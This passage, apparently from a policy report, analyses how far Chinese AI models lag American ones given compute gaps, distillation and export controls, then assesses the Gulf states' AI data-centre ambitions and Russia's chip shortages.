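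The lag may have grown since the summer. In late November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, while the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggests that the lag could reach nine months. Part of the change comes from new tests added to the index, on which Chinese models do worse.

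### Why a large compute gap means a short lag

80,000 Hours puts American compute at roughly 16 times China's. A lab with a sixteenth of the leader's compute builds roughly what the leader could build when the leader had that much, which wasn't long ago. The relevant quantity is effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the training methods.

Suppose that the leader's effective compute grows by a factor g each year. It was then smaller by a factor of gᵗ t years ago, and the follower is level with that earlier stage when gᵗ equals the compute ratio. Taking logarithms and converting years to months gives:

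lag in months = 12 × ln(compute ratio) ÷ ln(yearly growth of effective compute)

80,000 Hours cites an estimate that China would be about 13 months behind on compute alone. For a sixteenfold gap, this implies:

ln(growth) = 12 × ln(16) ÷ 13 ≈ 2.56

growth ≈ 13 times a year

That is fast but plausible. If better algorithms halve the compute needed every eight months, they provide 2.8-fold growth a year. The remaining factor of 4.6 would have to come from larger training runs, and outside estimates of their recent growth range from four to five times a year.

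The lag grows with the logarithm of the compute gap, so large changes in the gap have a fairly small effect on the lag. Doubling the gap from 16-fold to 32-fold would add only about three months. The lag also depends heavily on the growth rate. If effective compute grew only fivefold a year, the 16-fold gap would amount to a lag of 21 months. If AI progress slowed everywhere, China's lag in months would grow even if the capability gap stayed the same.

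The formula treats each country as a single lab, but Chinese developers share a small national supply of compute. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) combined. The formula also leaves out what followers learn by watching the leaders. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release. Several labs built reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, within months of OpenAI's first. Epoch AI doubts that this learning makes up for a tenfold shortage of compute, because the leaders study their followers' work too.

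### How much distillation helps

Distillation can shorten the lag further. A developer sends a stronger model many questions, records its answers and any accompanying reasoning, and trains a weaker model to reproduce them. The weaker model learns skills that the stronger one acquired by trial and error. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* reports that American developers now spend more than half of their compute on this kind of trial and error, so copying the results can save a lot of compute. In one experiment, training a small model on 800,000 examples from DeepSeek's best model raised its score on a mathematics test from 14.6 to 45.8 per cent.

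In distillation, the model trained on a stronger model's outputs still has to be large enough to learn from them. DeepSeek's R1 scored 79.8 per cent on AIME, a mathematics competition. A model with 32 billion parameters trained on R1's outputs scored 72.6 per cent, and one with 1.5 billion scored only 28.9. Epoch AI guesses, from evidence it calls patchy, that distillation helps as much as having several times the compute across a broad range of tasks, but probably not ten times.

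The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, credits distillation with removing about half the lag, as much as four times as many chips would, according to 80,000 Hours. The formula gives the same result:

12 × ln(16 ÷ 4) ÷ 2.56 ≈ 6.5 months

This matches the measured lag, but the match is weaker evidence than it looks. Four is the square root of 16, so halving the lag from a sixteenfold compute gap is always equivalent to having four times the chips, whatever the growth rate. If the institute derived one figure from the other, they count as a single piece of evidence. The starting ratio is also uncertain. With the sixfold gap that Rhodium Group found, compute alone would put China 8.4 months behind, and distillation and everything else would explain only about two months.

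American companies accuse Chinese labs of distilling their models on a large scale, in breach of their terms of service. Toner (2026), an AI policy researcher, told a US Senate committee that Anthropic had attributed over 16 million exchanges, made through more than 24,000 accounts, to DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax. By September 2026 Anthropic was reporting more than 180 million messages from five Chinese firms in five months. Outsiders have to rely on Anthropic's judgement of which customers were distilling.

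Tom's Hardware reports that several leading Chinese labs reject the claim that distillation explains their progress. According to a US official cited in The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique at meetings with the US Commerce Department in July, and said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft but made no firm commitments. The technique is indeed common. CNAS (2026), the Washington think tank, points out that many developers distil their own models, and that the Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit, used distillation for its open model Olmo 3.

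Some Western researchers also think the American companies exaggerate the role of distillation. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, argues that distillation gives a model a good start in reasoning but is far from the main source of Chinese progress. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* makes a similar point, citing Chinese technical papers whose innovations American researchers recognise.

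Better evidence of how much distillation matters may come soon. In July ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, told staff that the company wouldn't use distillation to improve its models, and acknowledged that it was falling behind as a result. Anthropic says that its new defences have reduced the data distillers collect by 90 to 99 per cent. If Chinese models fall several months further behind in 2027, distillation will look important to their progress, but the new American rule on rented chips should also slow them, and the two effects will be hard to separate.

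### Ways a follower could overtake

Zhang worried that distillation would let China keep closing the gap but make it "difficult to truly surpass" the leader, according to a Chinese news report quoted in AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*. Hindustan Times compares Chinese labs to a water-skier, who may at times move faster than the boat but never overtakes it. To take the lead, China would need something other than distillation.

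China's most secure way to lead would be to make advanced chips in enormous numbers. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* lists chip manufacturing as the first obstacle, and SMIC can't fully overcome it without EUV lithography machines. China may have a usable one by about 2030, but a factory needs many that run reliably. ASML built its first EUV prototype in 2001, and commercial chips made with EUV appeared in 2019. China could move faster because it knows that the technique works and has hired former ASML engineers. Even so, large-scale production would probably come well into the 2030s. To lead, China would then have to make more compute than TSMC's customers do, not just match their chips. Its electricity supply and factories might make that possible.

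**Looser American controls** would help China sooner, but probably not enough. In the most favourable of Rhodium Group's scenarios for China, the United States still has three times as much compute in 2030. At thirteenfold growth a year, that is a lag of about five months. Distillation could help close that gap but not create a lead, because a lab that has caught up has no stronger model to copy. Counting it as a fourfold gain in the formula would therefore wrongly put China ahead. Anthropic warns that without tighter rules Chinese labs could catch up by 2028 and even overtake, but its fuller summary of the same scenario describes China only as competitive near the frontier.

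**An American slowdown.** Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants developers to slow down, but only as much as their lead over China allows. If they slow down more, he warns, Chinese projects "will pull ahead". Qian quotes this warning in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* and argues that Americans overestimate the danger. By the formula's rough estimate, if American developers stopped completely and Chinese effective compute kept growing thirteenfold a year, China would reach the American level with its own compute in 13 months. If American developers halved their pace instead, it would take about 26 months.

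Distillation could bring Chinese models close to American ones in perhaps half that time. But their progress would probably slow once American labs stopped producing new models and ideas to copy. Qian adds that China's spare electricity wouldn't make up for its shortage of chips during a slowdown. The American lead therefore seems likely to survive a short or partial pause, but probably not a complete stop of more than a year.

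**A better algorithm.** To catch up without copying, a Chinese lab would need a method that made its compute about sixteen times as productive. The most important recent methods came from companies with a great deal of compute. Google developed the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, and OpenAI released the first reasoning model. Testing a new idea takes many experiments, and some ideas help only in very large training runs. A shortage of chips encourages labs to try riskier ideas, and Epoch AI doesn't rule out a breakthrough that lets one of them take the lead. But American companies would try to copy it and could then run it on far more chips, so China's lead might last only months.

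China could match a leading American model by stealing its trained parameters, but it would still need chips to run the model and to train a better one.

A war over Taiwan might destroy the world's main supply of advanced chips without giving it to China. Even if Chinese forces captured TSMC's factories intact, the machines would need parts, software and maintenance from the Netherlands and other countries, which would probably refuse to provide them. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that ASML and TSMC had ways to disable the most advanced machines remotely.

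If a war stopped chip production in Taiwan, the United States would lose more new chips than China, because Nvidia, AMD and Google all depend on Taiwan while SMIC's factories are on the mainland. But the United States wouldn't need many new chips to stay ahead. Huawei's output in 2026 is only about 4 per cent of Nvidia's, so American companies could match it if factories outside Taiwan replaced that share of Nvidia's current sales. The chips already in American data centres would also keep working for several years, while China could lose access to foreign memory and to the chips it rents abroad. China could take the lead through a war only if its own factories escaped serious damage and those of the United States and its allies took many years to recover.

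### Could recursive self-improvement make the American lead permanent?

If AI systems took over AI research, a lag of the same length could matter much more. If American labs built models that doubled the pace of research, and Chinese labs reached the same level six and a half months later, the American labs would make thirteen months of progress at the old pace in the meantime. Once the Chinese labs also sped up, they would still be six and a half months behind, but with twice as much progress to catch up on. If research became ten times as fast, the same lag would amount to more than five years of progress at the old pace.

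The lag could also lengthen, because automated researchers need chips. A country with sixteen times the compute could run many more automated researchers and test many more of their ideas, which is why Anthropic expects an advantage in compute to last. Epoch AI agrees that AI-driven research could widen the capability gap even if the compute gap stayed the same. Distillation would help less if American companies kept their best research models to themselves. Researchers at Chinese labs told Hindustan Times that self-improvement may also require sophisticated infrastructure, which labs that rely on distillation won't have.

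Sceptics such as Jensen Huang reply that the effects will be gradual. Rhodium Group describes recursive self-improvement as a spectrum, since developers have used AI for years to write code and improve how chips run. It judges that models can't yet build their successors without human help, but may soon be able to. Automated researchers would still have to wait for experiments to finish, and new improvements might become harder to find. If research sped up by a tenth each year rather than tenfold, followers would have time to adopt the same tools, and China could build its chip industry in the meantime.

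How much AI speeds up research therefore matters more than whether people call the speed-up recursive self-improvement. In April 2026 Epoch AI judged the gains to be perhaps noticeable but not decisive, and expected that to change within a few years.

### Forecasts of China overtaking the United States

In May 2025 Recorded Future (2025), a company that analyses security threats, judged that China was unlikely to surpass the United States for long on the timeline China wanted. It expected China to be a close second, though its models might lead at times or in some sectors. Kimi K3's success in front-end coding a year later fits that forecast well.

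Forecasts made in 2026 depend mostly on chips. In April, Epoch AI thought the gap was unlikely to narrow much over the next two to three years, but was less certain about later years. In May, Anthropic warned of a scenario for 2028 that depends on American policy, but did not say how likely it was.

State of AI's *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead?* predicts that a Chinese lab will overtake American labs on a major leaderboard. The lab could do so without gaining a lead that lasts for months, because one release can top a ranking until a rival's next model comes out.

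AI company leaders disagree about the gap, often in line with their interests. Huang, who wanted to sell more chips to China, said China was "nanoseconds behind" the United States. Tang Jie of Zhipu AI, whose company needs those chips, has said the gap may be widening. None of the dated forecasts extends far into the 2030s, when China might have its own EUV machines.

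## The Gulf states: capital and power without their own chips

The Gulf monarchies have the money and energy for large AI data centres, but no advanced chip industry, and they need American approval for nearly every AI chip they buy. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) has the broadest access to those chips and the largest project. Saudi Arabia has comparable plans but a weaker licence, and Qatar mostly buys shares in foreign AI companies. None of the three has a model close to the frontier, so the case for a Gulf lead depends on what they could do with the chips they are now importing.

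### From hosting machines to controlling a developer

A country can host a huge data centre and still have little influence over AI. A state that only hosts compute supplies land, power and permits, while a foreign company decides what the machines do. A state-controlled company that owns the chips can choose its own customers and projects, within the terms of the export licence. To train its own models, a state also needs researchers who can make thousands of chips work together. To control a frontier developer through shares, it needs enough votes to choose who runs the company.

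These are rough steps from hosting to control, although a state can skip some. Qatar, for example, owns shares in frontier developers but hosts very little compute. Hosting or owning machines brings income and some bargaining power, but a state gets better models than its rivals only if it trains them or controls a company that does.

### Stargate UAE

The UAE's main AI company is G42. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, the national security adviser and the president's brother, controls it. Microsoft and the American investment firm Silver Lake own shares. G42's cloud division, Core42, rents out computing power. Sheikh Tahnoun also chairs MGX, a state-backed fund that buys stakes in AI companies and data centres around the world.

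When President Trump visited Abu Dhabi in May 2025, the U.S. and UAE governments announced a 5-gigawatt campus led by G42. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) describes it as the largest such project outside the United States. The first part is Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt cluster that G42 is building and OpenAI and Oracle are to operate with Nvidia chips. The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report, puts the cluster's cost at $30 billion. Nvidia's chief executive has put the cost of a site that size at $50–60 billion, so the lower figure may leave out part of the equipment.

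The campus's first 200 megawatts were nearly finished in October 2026, according to El Colombiano's *¿Por qué ni la guerra frena el auge de la inteligencia artificial*. If the campus uses as much power per H100e as Colossus 2, they could run about 235,000 H100e, nearly three times the compute at Huawei's Horinger site. The full 5 gigawatts could run almost 6 million H100e, roughly what all Chinese companies have today, but the campus is years from completion.

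American companies would also use most of the cluster. Reuters reported in 2025 that a preliminary deal would send a fifth of the imported chips to G42 and the rest to American firms operating in the UAE. Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, has said that Stargate UAE will be able to connect every Emirati government agency and commercial institution to the most advanced models, which describes inference rather than training. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements in Abu Dhabi with the government, energy companies and state investors (Lee, 2026, *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*). The UAE hosts the cluster and owns much of it, but OpenAI owns the models and decides how to improve them.

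Far fewer chips have arrived than the US and UAE governments first discussed. Egan describes a plan to let the UAE import 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year. In November 2025 Washington approved the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips for G42, or roughly 85,000 H100e. Khaleej Times' *UAE a 'great American ally', says US official* (2026) reports that the UAE's ambassador in Washington, Yousef Al Otaiba, announced the first delivery in May 2026 but didn't say how many chips it included. Microsoft had already brought some chips into the country under its own licences.

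### Washington's conditions

In return for the chips, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in Stargate data centres in the United States. The November 2025 approval also required a Regulated Technology Environment, a set of security controls under joint American and Emirati oversight.

In July 2026 BIS, the US export control agency, went further and let approved buyers in the UAE import advanced AI chips without a licence. *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), published in the Federal Register, names G42, Core42 and eight American companies, including OpenAI, Microsoft, Oracle and xAI. BIS also intends to look favourably on applications involving MGX. Other companies in the UAE still need a licence. Holland & Knight notes that the November 2026 rule on Chinese remote access keeps this arrangement.

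G42 and Core42 will lose their status on 6 April 2027 unless they become American companies or BIS approves them again. The rule doesn't define an American company. EnterpriseAM's *Will G42 become a US company?* (2026) reports that export control experts had never seen such a clause. They didn't know whether G42 would have to register in an American state, sell a majority of its shares, or put its most sensitive business under a separate American board. G42 has held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake. A sale would let the UAE keep its chips, but it would no longer control the company that owns them.

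June Park, a political economist, told EnterpriseAM (*A chip deadline and a war*, 2026) that Abu Dhabi is more likely to hold on to its status than to restructure G42. She expects the ambiguity to last as long as Washington sees commercial benefits and no evidence of risk.

The same rule gives Emirati government agencies, including the armed forces, licence-free access to advanced chips with no expiry date. A ministry could therefore still buy them if G42 lost its status, though state-owned companies and government contractors couldn't use this route. But BIS wrote the rule and could change it.

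American politics adds to the uncertainty. *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026) reports that MGX invested $2 billion in the exchange Binance using a digital currency from World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency company. Another Abu Dhabi company bought 49 per cent of World Liberty. Senator Elizabeth Warren attacked the July rule, and other Democrats have questioned whether these deals influenced chip approvals. No public evidence shows that they did, but a future administration might want to review the policy because of this history.

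### Saudi Arabia and Humain

Saudi Arabia set up its national AI company, Humain, in May 2025, with Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman as chairman. The kingdom's Public Investment Fund now owns 51 per cent. The state oil company, Aramco, acquired the other 49 per cent on 1 November 2026, according to Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure*.

Humain wants 3 gigawatts of data-centre capacity by 2030 and more than 6 gigawatts by 2034. Its target for 2027 alone is 1.7 gigawatts. The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) reports that its latest order from Nvidia is for 84 megawatts, or about 27,000 chips. Only 14 megawatts was due to begin arriving in 2026, and 50 of the remaining 70 are for an unnamed American customer. Humain has other suppliers too. The National's *Saudi Arabia expands AI capacity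 with AMD and Cisco* (2026) describes a system with AMD chips that is already running, with up to 1 gigawatt planned by 2030. Even so, the known purchases suggest Humain is operating tens of megawatts so far.

Humain's chip plans have shrunk less than its critics might expect, but most have yet to be carried out. Amwal's *هُومَان تتسلم أول شحنة من أحدث رقاقات الذكاء الاصطناعي من NVIDIA* reports the first delivery and says that in late 2025 Humain talked of deploying up to 600,000 Nvidia units in three years, some of them in the United States. Semafor's *Video AI startup shifts compute to Saudi as AI chips arrive* puts the company's need at 400,000 over four years. In November 2025 the United States approved 35,000 for Humain, the same number as for G42. Unlike G42, Humain still depends on a licence that Washington can revoke for a particular product or user.

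Foreign companies will use much of the Saudi capacity. xAI plans a site of more than 500 megawatts there for its Grok models, and Amazon is to run up to 150,000 Nvidia chips in Riyadh. EnterpriseAM's *Humain signs Nebius for up to 50 MW* (2026) reports that Humain has a preliminary agreement to provide Nebius, a cloud company, with space in the new city of Neom from late 2027. Humain needs such tenants because it wants to borrow against signed contracts and rely less on its shareholders' money. This makes sense as a property business, but capacity promised to tenants can't be used to train a Saudi model.

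### Qatar

Qatar's sovereign wealth fund, the Qatar Investment Authority (QIA), has invested in Anthropic and xAI. In December 2025 it launched an AI company called Qai, which announced a $20 billion venture with the Canadian investment firm Brookfield to build data centres in Qatar and elsewhere. Most of this was still only planned in 2026. Qatar also lacks the UAE's special status. Morrison Foerster explains that the November 2026 rule restores licence requirements for a group of countries that includes Qatar and Saudi Arabia.

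Bilal Baloch, writing for the Atlantic Council (2026), an American think tank, thinks Qatar is aiming for a role in AI diplomacy and governance. A country of about 3 million people that has long acted as a mediator might do that well. The role wouldn't require a frontier model, which Qatar isn't seriously trying to build.

### Falcon, K2 and the frontier

The best evidence about the Gulf's technical ability comes from Abu Dhabi. In September 2023, the Technology Innovation Institute, a government research centre, released Falcon 180B, which was briefly among the strongest open-weight models in the world. Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) makes the K2 models, which are unrelated to the Chinese Kimi K2. The table compares their scores with those of a leading American model from about the same time.

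| Emirati model | Test | Score | American model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 180B, September 2023 | MMLU, exam questions in 57 subjects | 70.6 | GPT-4, March 2023 | 86.4 |
| K2 Think, September 2025 | GPQA Diamond, advanced science questions | 71.1 | GPT-5, August 2025 | 85.7 |
| K2-V2, December 2025 | Artificial Analysis index of several tests | 46 | Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | 73 |

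The first two results come from the developers themselves. MBZUAI presented K2 Think as a rival to much larger models in mathematics, but researchers at ETH Zurich found that its training data had included some of the test problems and that its developers had compared it with other models on unequal terms. MBZUAI also built K2 Think by further training Qwen, an open-weight model from Alibaba, so it wasn't an independent achievement.

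K2-V2 is a fairer test because MBZUAI trained it from scratch. It has 70 billion parameters and learned from about 12 trillion tokens. Falcon 180B had more parameters but only 3.5 trillion tokens, so the rule of thumb for training compute gives:

Falcon 180B: 6 × 180 billion × 3.5 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁴ operations

K2-V2: 6 × 70 billion × 12 trillion ≈ 5.0 × 10²⁴ operations

Falcon used about a sixth of the compute of the leading models of 2023. K2-V2 used about a hundredth of what Grok 4 had used a few months earlier. The UAE's models improved, but its largest training runs hardly grew, while those at the frontier grew much larger. By the formula from the previous section, a hundredfold gap in compute means a lag of about 22 months. The Technology Innovation Institute has since concentrated on smaller models, including some for Arabic. Building Arabic models may be sensible, because more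 than 400 million people speak the language, but it makes up only 0.6 per cent of the training data of leading models, according to an estimate cited by Baloch.

Saudi Arabia and Qatar are further behind. Saudi Arabia's Humain runs its chatbot on ALLaM, an Arabic model whose early versions built on Meta's open-weight Llama. One version of Fanar, an Arabic model from Qatar's Hamad Bin Khalifa University, started from Google's Gemma.

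More chips would help the UAE catch up, but the country also depends on foreigners to use them. MBZUAI's president, Eric Xing, came from Carnegie Mellon University in the United States, and in 2025 MBZUAI opened a laboratory in Silicon Valley to reach researchers who didn't want to move. Three engineers who had worked on Falcon left in 2023 to start Adaptive ML, a company with offices in Paris and New York. Baloch, a partner at an Abu Dhabi venture capital firm and generally an optimist about the region, calls talent the "binding constraint" and expects deep research capacity to take a generation to build.

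### Buying into the leaders

Even if the Gulf can't train a frontier model, it can invest in companies that do. MGX has invested in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and in February 2026 it helped lead a $30 billion funding round for Anthropic. Lee reports that Gulf funds have also discussed joining a $20–30 billion round for OpenAI.

These stakes are worth large sums but give Gulf investors only small shares of the companies. When Anthropic filed to list on the stock market in October 2026, no Gulf investor owned 5 per cent, the level that would have required disclosure. Existing investors expected a valuation of $1.5–1.75 trillion. At the lower figure, 5 per cent would cost $75 billion and a bare majority more than $750 billion. Abu Dhabi's funds, which hold about $1.7 trillion in total, might in theory raise enough for a majority by selling nearly half their assets.

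Even then, Gulf funds probably couldn't take control of these companies. A US government committee reviews foreign investments that affect national security and can recommend that the president block them. Anthropic gives a separate trust the power to choose a majority of its directors, OpenAI's non-profit foundation controls its board, and Elon Musk controls xAI through SpaceX. A Gulf fund can expect profit, and the companies may be more receptive when it wants data centres, but it can't expect a say in which models they train.

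Buying shares in American companies wouldn't get the Gulf states around American control, because the law limits even a controlling shareholder. Baloch describes an episode in June 2026 in which US export restrictions led Anthropic to disable its two most capable models worldwide. He concludes that the government with legal authority over a developer has authority over its models, wherever they run, and he sees this as a reason for the Gulf to build its own.

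| State | Hosting | Owning | Training | Shares in frontier developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | 5 GW planned, first 200 MW nearly finished | G42 and Core42, licence-free until April 2027 | Falcon and K2, well behind the frontier | Minority stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI |
| Saudi Arabia | Over 6 GW planned by 2034, tens of megawatts running | Humain, under a licence Washington can revoke | ALLaM, mainly for Arabic | Small stakes, including in xAI |
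| Qatar | Mostly plans | Little so far | Fanar, for Arabic | Minority stakes in Anthropic and xAI |

### The case for a Gulf lead

Supporters of the Gulf's chances point first to energy. The full Abu Dhabi campus would need about a quarter as much power as the UAE now uses, according to *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026). The four nuclear reactors at Barakah, which took twelve years to build, already supply about that much to the country, so the UAE would have to add roughly the equivalent of a second Barakah. Solar power is quicker to build. The state energy company Masdar is building 5.2 gigawatts of panels with enough batteries to supply 1 gigawatt day and night, as much as Stargate UAE would need. The UAE can probably power the campus's first gigawatt easily and all five with some difficulty.

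Fast permits give the UAE a small advantage. A typical Emirati project saves two months over an American one, which is worth around $90 million, or about 1 per cent of the value of a 100-megawatt site, based on the cost of delay that Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate. A six-month delay because of the war with Iran, combined with more expensive materials and insurance, would put Emirati returns 1.7 per cent below American ones.

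Gulf rulers can also invest without worrying about next quarter's share price. By Baloch's count, their sovereign funds put more than $23 billion into AI and digital infrastructure in 2025, more than half of it from Mubadala, one of Abu Dhabi's funds. But that is only about a tenth of what Amazon alone expects to spend in 2026.

Baloch compares the Gulf's position between Washington and Beijing with that of India under Jawaharlal Nehru, who refused to join either side in the Cold War. On this view, the Gulf can play the two powers off against each other, and could turn to Huawei if the United States refused it chips. Saudi Arabia has hosted a Huawei cloud region since 2023, and Emirati funds still invest in China.

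But Huawei has few chips to offer. A one-gigawatt data centre as efficient as Colossus 2 holds over 1.1 million H100e, more than Huawei's entire 2026 output of about 880,000, and Chinese developers want all of that output. Threatening to buy Chinese chips might embarrass Washington, which wants other countries to use American technology, but Huawei couldn't fill the data centres that Abu Dhabi and Riyadh have planned. Emirati officials don't seem to be making the threat now. "We are not hedging," Al Otaiba said in May, according to Khaleej Times' *World's largest AI campus 'now under construction' in UAE* (2026).

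Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, sees a slower route to autonomy. He told EnterpriseAM that the Gulf gains it by joining America's computing network, because American companies will come to depend on Gulf sites. That dependence could give the Gulf more say over prices and supply, though the United States could still replace the sites more easily than the Gulf could replace the chips. Even Egan, who favours the partnerships, recommends safeguards to keep the UAE and Saudi Arabia from overtaking the United States in compute.

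### Oil money, small populations and missiles

Abu Dhabi's fund Mubadala has long held most of the shares in GlobalFoundries, a chipmaker with factories in the United States, Germany and Singapore. In 2018 the company stopped trying to make the most advanced chips because it cost too much, and it now makes older kinds for cars, phones and other devices. If a fund with Mubadala's resources couldn't keep an established chipmaker at the frontier, a new Gulf chip industry is very unlikely.

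Oil income limits Saudi Arabia's spending more than its neighbours'. In 2025 the IMF estimated that Saudi Arabia needed oil at about $92 a barrel to balance its budget, while the UAE needed about $50 and Qatar less. Prices averaged below $70 that year, and Aramco cut its total dividends from $124 billion to about $85 billion. The war makes 2026 a poor guide to the trend. But if prices fall again, Humain will have to compete for money with the kingdom's new cities, its 2034 football World Cup and its armed forces.

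The Gulf also has few citizens. The UAE has about 11 million residents, but only about one in ten is a citizen, and the share in Qatar is similar. Saudi Arabia has about 35 million people, more than half of them Saudi. All three countries can recruit abroad, as Falcon and K2 show, but foreign experts can leave, and the war has given them a reason to do so.

Iran began firing at Gulf states that host American forces after the United States and Israel attacked it in February 2026. In March its attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain. Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed responsibility for the strike in Bahrain. Amazon acknowledged in September that it couldn't restore data that customers had kept only in one of its Emirati zones. In April Iran's armed forces released a video with a map of Stargate UAE, which is near Al Dhafra Air Base, where American troops are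 based. Saudi Arabia is also exposed. On 10 October a Houthi attack from Yemen killed at least 13 people at Riyadh's international airport.

Construction has continued in both countries, but Emirati officials are reconsidering the design of their campus. Reuters' sources expect its later parts to become a network of sites across the country, some underground, with interceptors and jamming equipment. G42 says work is going ahead as planned. Dispersal would make the system harder to destroy, but it would also make the largest training runs harder, because chips in a single run exchange huge amounts of data. Answering users' questions is easier to divide among distant sites.

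Insurance is another cost. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite an estimate that the price of $100 million of war insurance in the Gulf rose nineteenfold to $5 million. At that rate, fully insuring a $30 billion cluster would cost $1.5 billion a year. An American company can move its customers to a data centre in another country after an attack, but a government that relies on its own machines at home would have nowhere else to run its systems.

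### What a host government could gain by seizing the machines

The Gulf states have taken control of foreign companies' assets before. In the 1970s Saudi Arabia bought out the American owners of Aramco in stages, and Abu Dhabi took majority stakes in its oil concessions. Could either do the same with American data centres?

A government could seize the data centres in a day and put the chips to use, since Nvidia says they contain no kill switch. Stargate UAE's first 200 megawatts could power 235,000 H100 equivalents, which could complete a training run the size of Grok 4's in about two months at 40 per cent of their top speed. If the government had researchers who could manage the run, it could produce a model roughly at the level of the leading models of mid-2025, perhaps somewhat better with newer methods. It could also run good open-weight models for its army and police, though it can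 already do that with chips it buys legally.

The parameters of a frontier model would be a greater prize, if the operator stored them on the site. OpenAI could keep them encrypted and hold the keys abroad, but a model has to be decrypted inside the chips while it answers users. A government would be more likely to succeed by copying the model secretly with help from staff than by sending soldiers, because the operator could cancel the keys and shut down the system when the soldiers arrived. Even a successful theft would yield only the current model of the leading American company, which would go on to train the next one.

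If the UAE seized the AI chips on its territory, the United States would immediately stop deliveries of chips, spare parts and software, and it could freeze Emirati assets. According to BIS, the UAE has invested over $1 trillion in the United States. It also relies on American forces for protection against Iran. The seized chips would fall behind newer ones within a few years, unlike a seized oil field, which keeps producing for decades.

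A seizure would be more tempting if the host government had already lost its access to chips, or if recursive self-improvement made a few months of extra compute very valuable. The government could also give the machines to someone with the researchers to use them. A gigawatt of American chips would increase the compute available to Chinese companies by about a fifth. BIS's remote-access rule forbids this without a licence, but if the government were willing to break with Washington, the United States could only punish it afterwards.

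Short of that, a host could gain more by threatening to cut the power. It could ask for better terms, a larger share of the compute or early access to new models, and American companies might agree rather than leave billions of dollars of chips idle. This leverage will grow if the Gulf builds the data centres it has announced. The whole Middle East now has about 1 gigawatt of data-centre capacity of all kinds, according to figures from the property firm JLL reported by EnterpriseAM, and Colossus 2 alone uses nearly as much.

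## Russia, Iran, North Korea and the smaller autocracies

In September 2017 Vladimir Putin told students that whoever led in AI would become "the ruler of the world". Sergey Boyarsky, head of the Russian parliament's committee on information policy, said in 2026 that only China, the United States and Russia were in the race (bne IntelliNews, *Russia adopts AI regulations, lags behind in the race*, 2026). That year, according to United24 Media, a Ukrainian outlet, Putin said Russia was one of three countries able to develop their own models for sensitive uses such as government and defence. Even this narrower claim is hard to accept, since companies in France and South Korea also train their own large models.

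### How many chips Russia has

Nobody outside Russia's companies knows how much AI compute the country has. The largest Russian AI machine with a published speed is Chervonenkis, which belongs to the search company Yandex and ranked 19th on the TOP500 list of supercomputers in 2021. It has 1,592 Nvidia A100 chips, the predecessor to the H100, equivalent to about 500 H100s. Russian companies have bought more chips since then but rarely disclose how many.

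Their budgets give a rough ceiling. bne IntelliNews puts the combined AI hardware budget of all Russian companies at $1.5–2.5 billion, presumably for a year. A gigawatt site needs about $35 billion of Nvidia equipment and holds roughly 1.1 million H100e, so at ordinary prices:

$35 billion ÷ 1,100,000 ≈ $32,000 per H100e

$1.5–2.5 billion ÷ $32,000 ≈ 47,000–78,000 H100e

Even the upper figure is a little less than Huawei's Horinger site holds and under half a per cent of the world's AI compute, which Stanford HAI (2026) puts at 17.1 million H100e.

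Russian companies probably can't buy many advanced chips. The United States and its allies have banned sales of these chips to Russia since 2022, so buyers rely on middlemen in third countries, who charge more. RFE/RL (2025) reported that sellers in countries such as Kazakhstan couldn't get chips quickly or in large quantities, and that Nvidia wouldn't honour the warranties. Novaya Gazeta Europe, a Russian newspaper in exile, found that this trade had shrunk from thousands of servers in 2024 to dozens in 2026, according to bne IntelliNews. A typical AI server holds eight chips, so dozens of servers would hold only a few hundred. The Atlantic Council's *Russia wants to sell 'sovereign AI' abroad* cites a Wall Street Journal report that imports of AI-related chips in 2024 were 84 per cent below their pre-war level, though that figure leaves out some shipments through third countries.

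Expectations for Russian AI computing have fallen far. Tom's Hardware's *Russia Plans to Use Banned Nvidia H100 GPUs* described an older plan for up to ten supercomputers by 2030, each with 10,000–15,000 H100s. In 2026 the most widely used graphics processor among surveyed Russian companies was Nvidia's A4000, a mid-range workstation card from 2021, according to bne IntelliNews' *Russia is not even a contender in the global AI race* (2026).

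### Chipmaking

Russia can design processors but can't manufacture modern ones. Until the invasion of Ukraine, TSMC made both of the country's main processor families, Elbrus and Baikal. The Russia Program's *Russia Is Drifting from U.S. to Chinese Technological Dependency* reports that more than 300,000 finished or partly finished Baikal chips were stranded in Taiwan. The Russian government then turned to the Chinese manufacturers SMIC and Hua Hong, which refused the work because they feared American sanctions.

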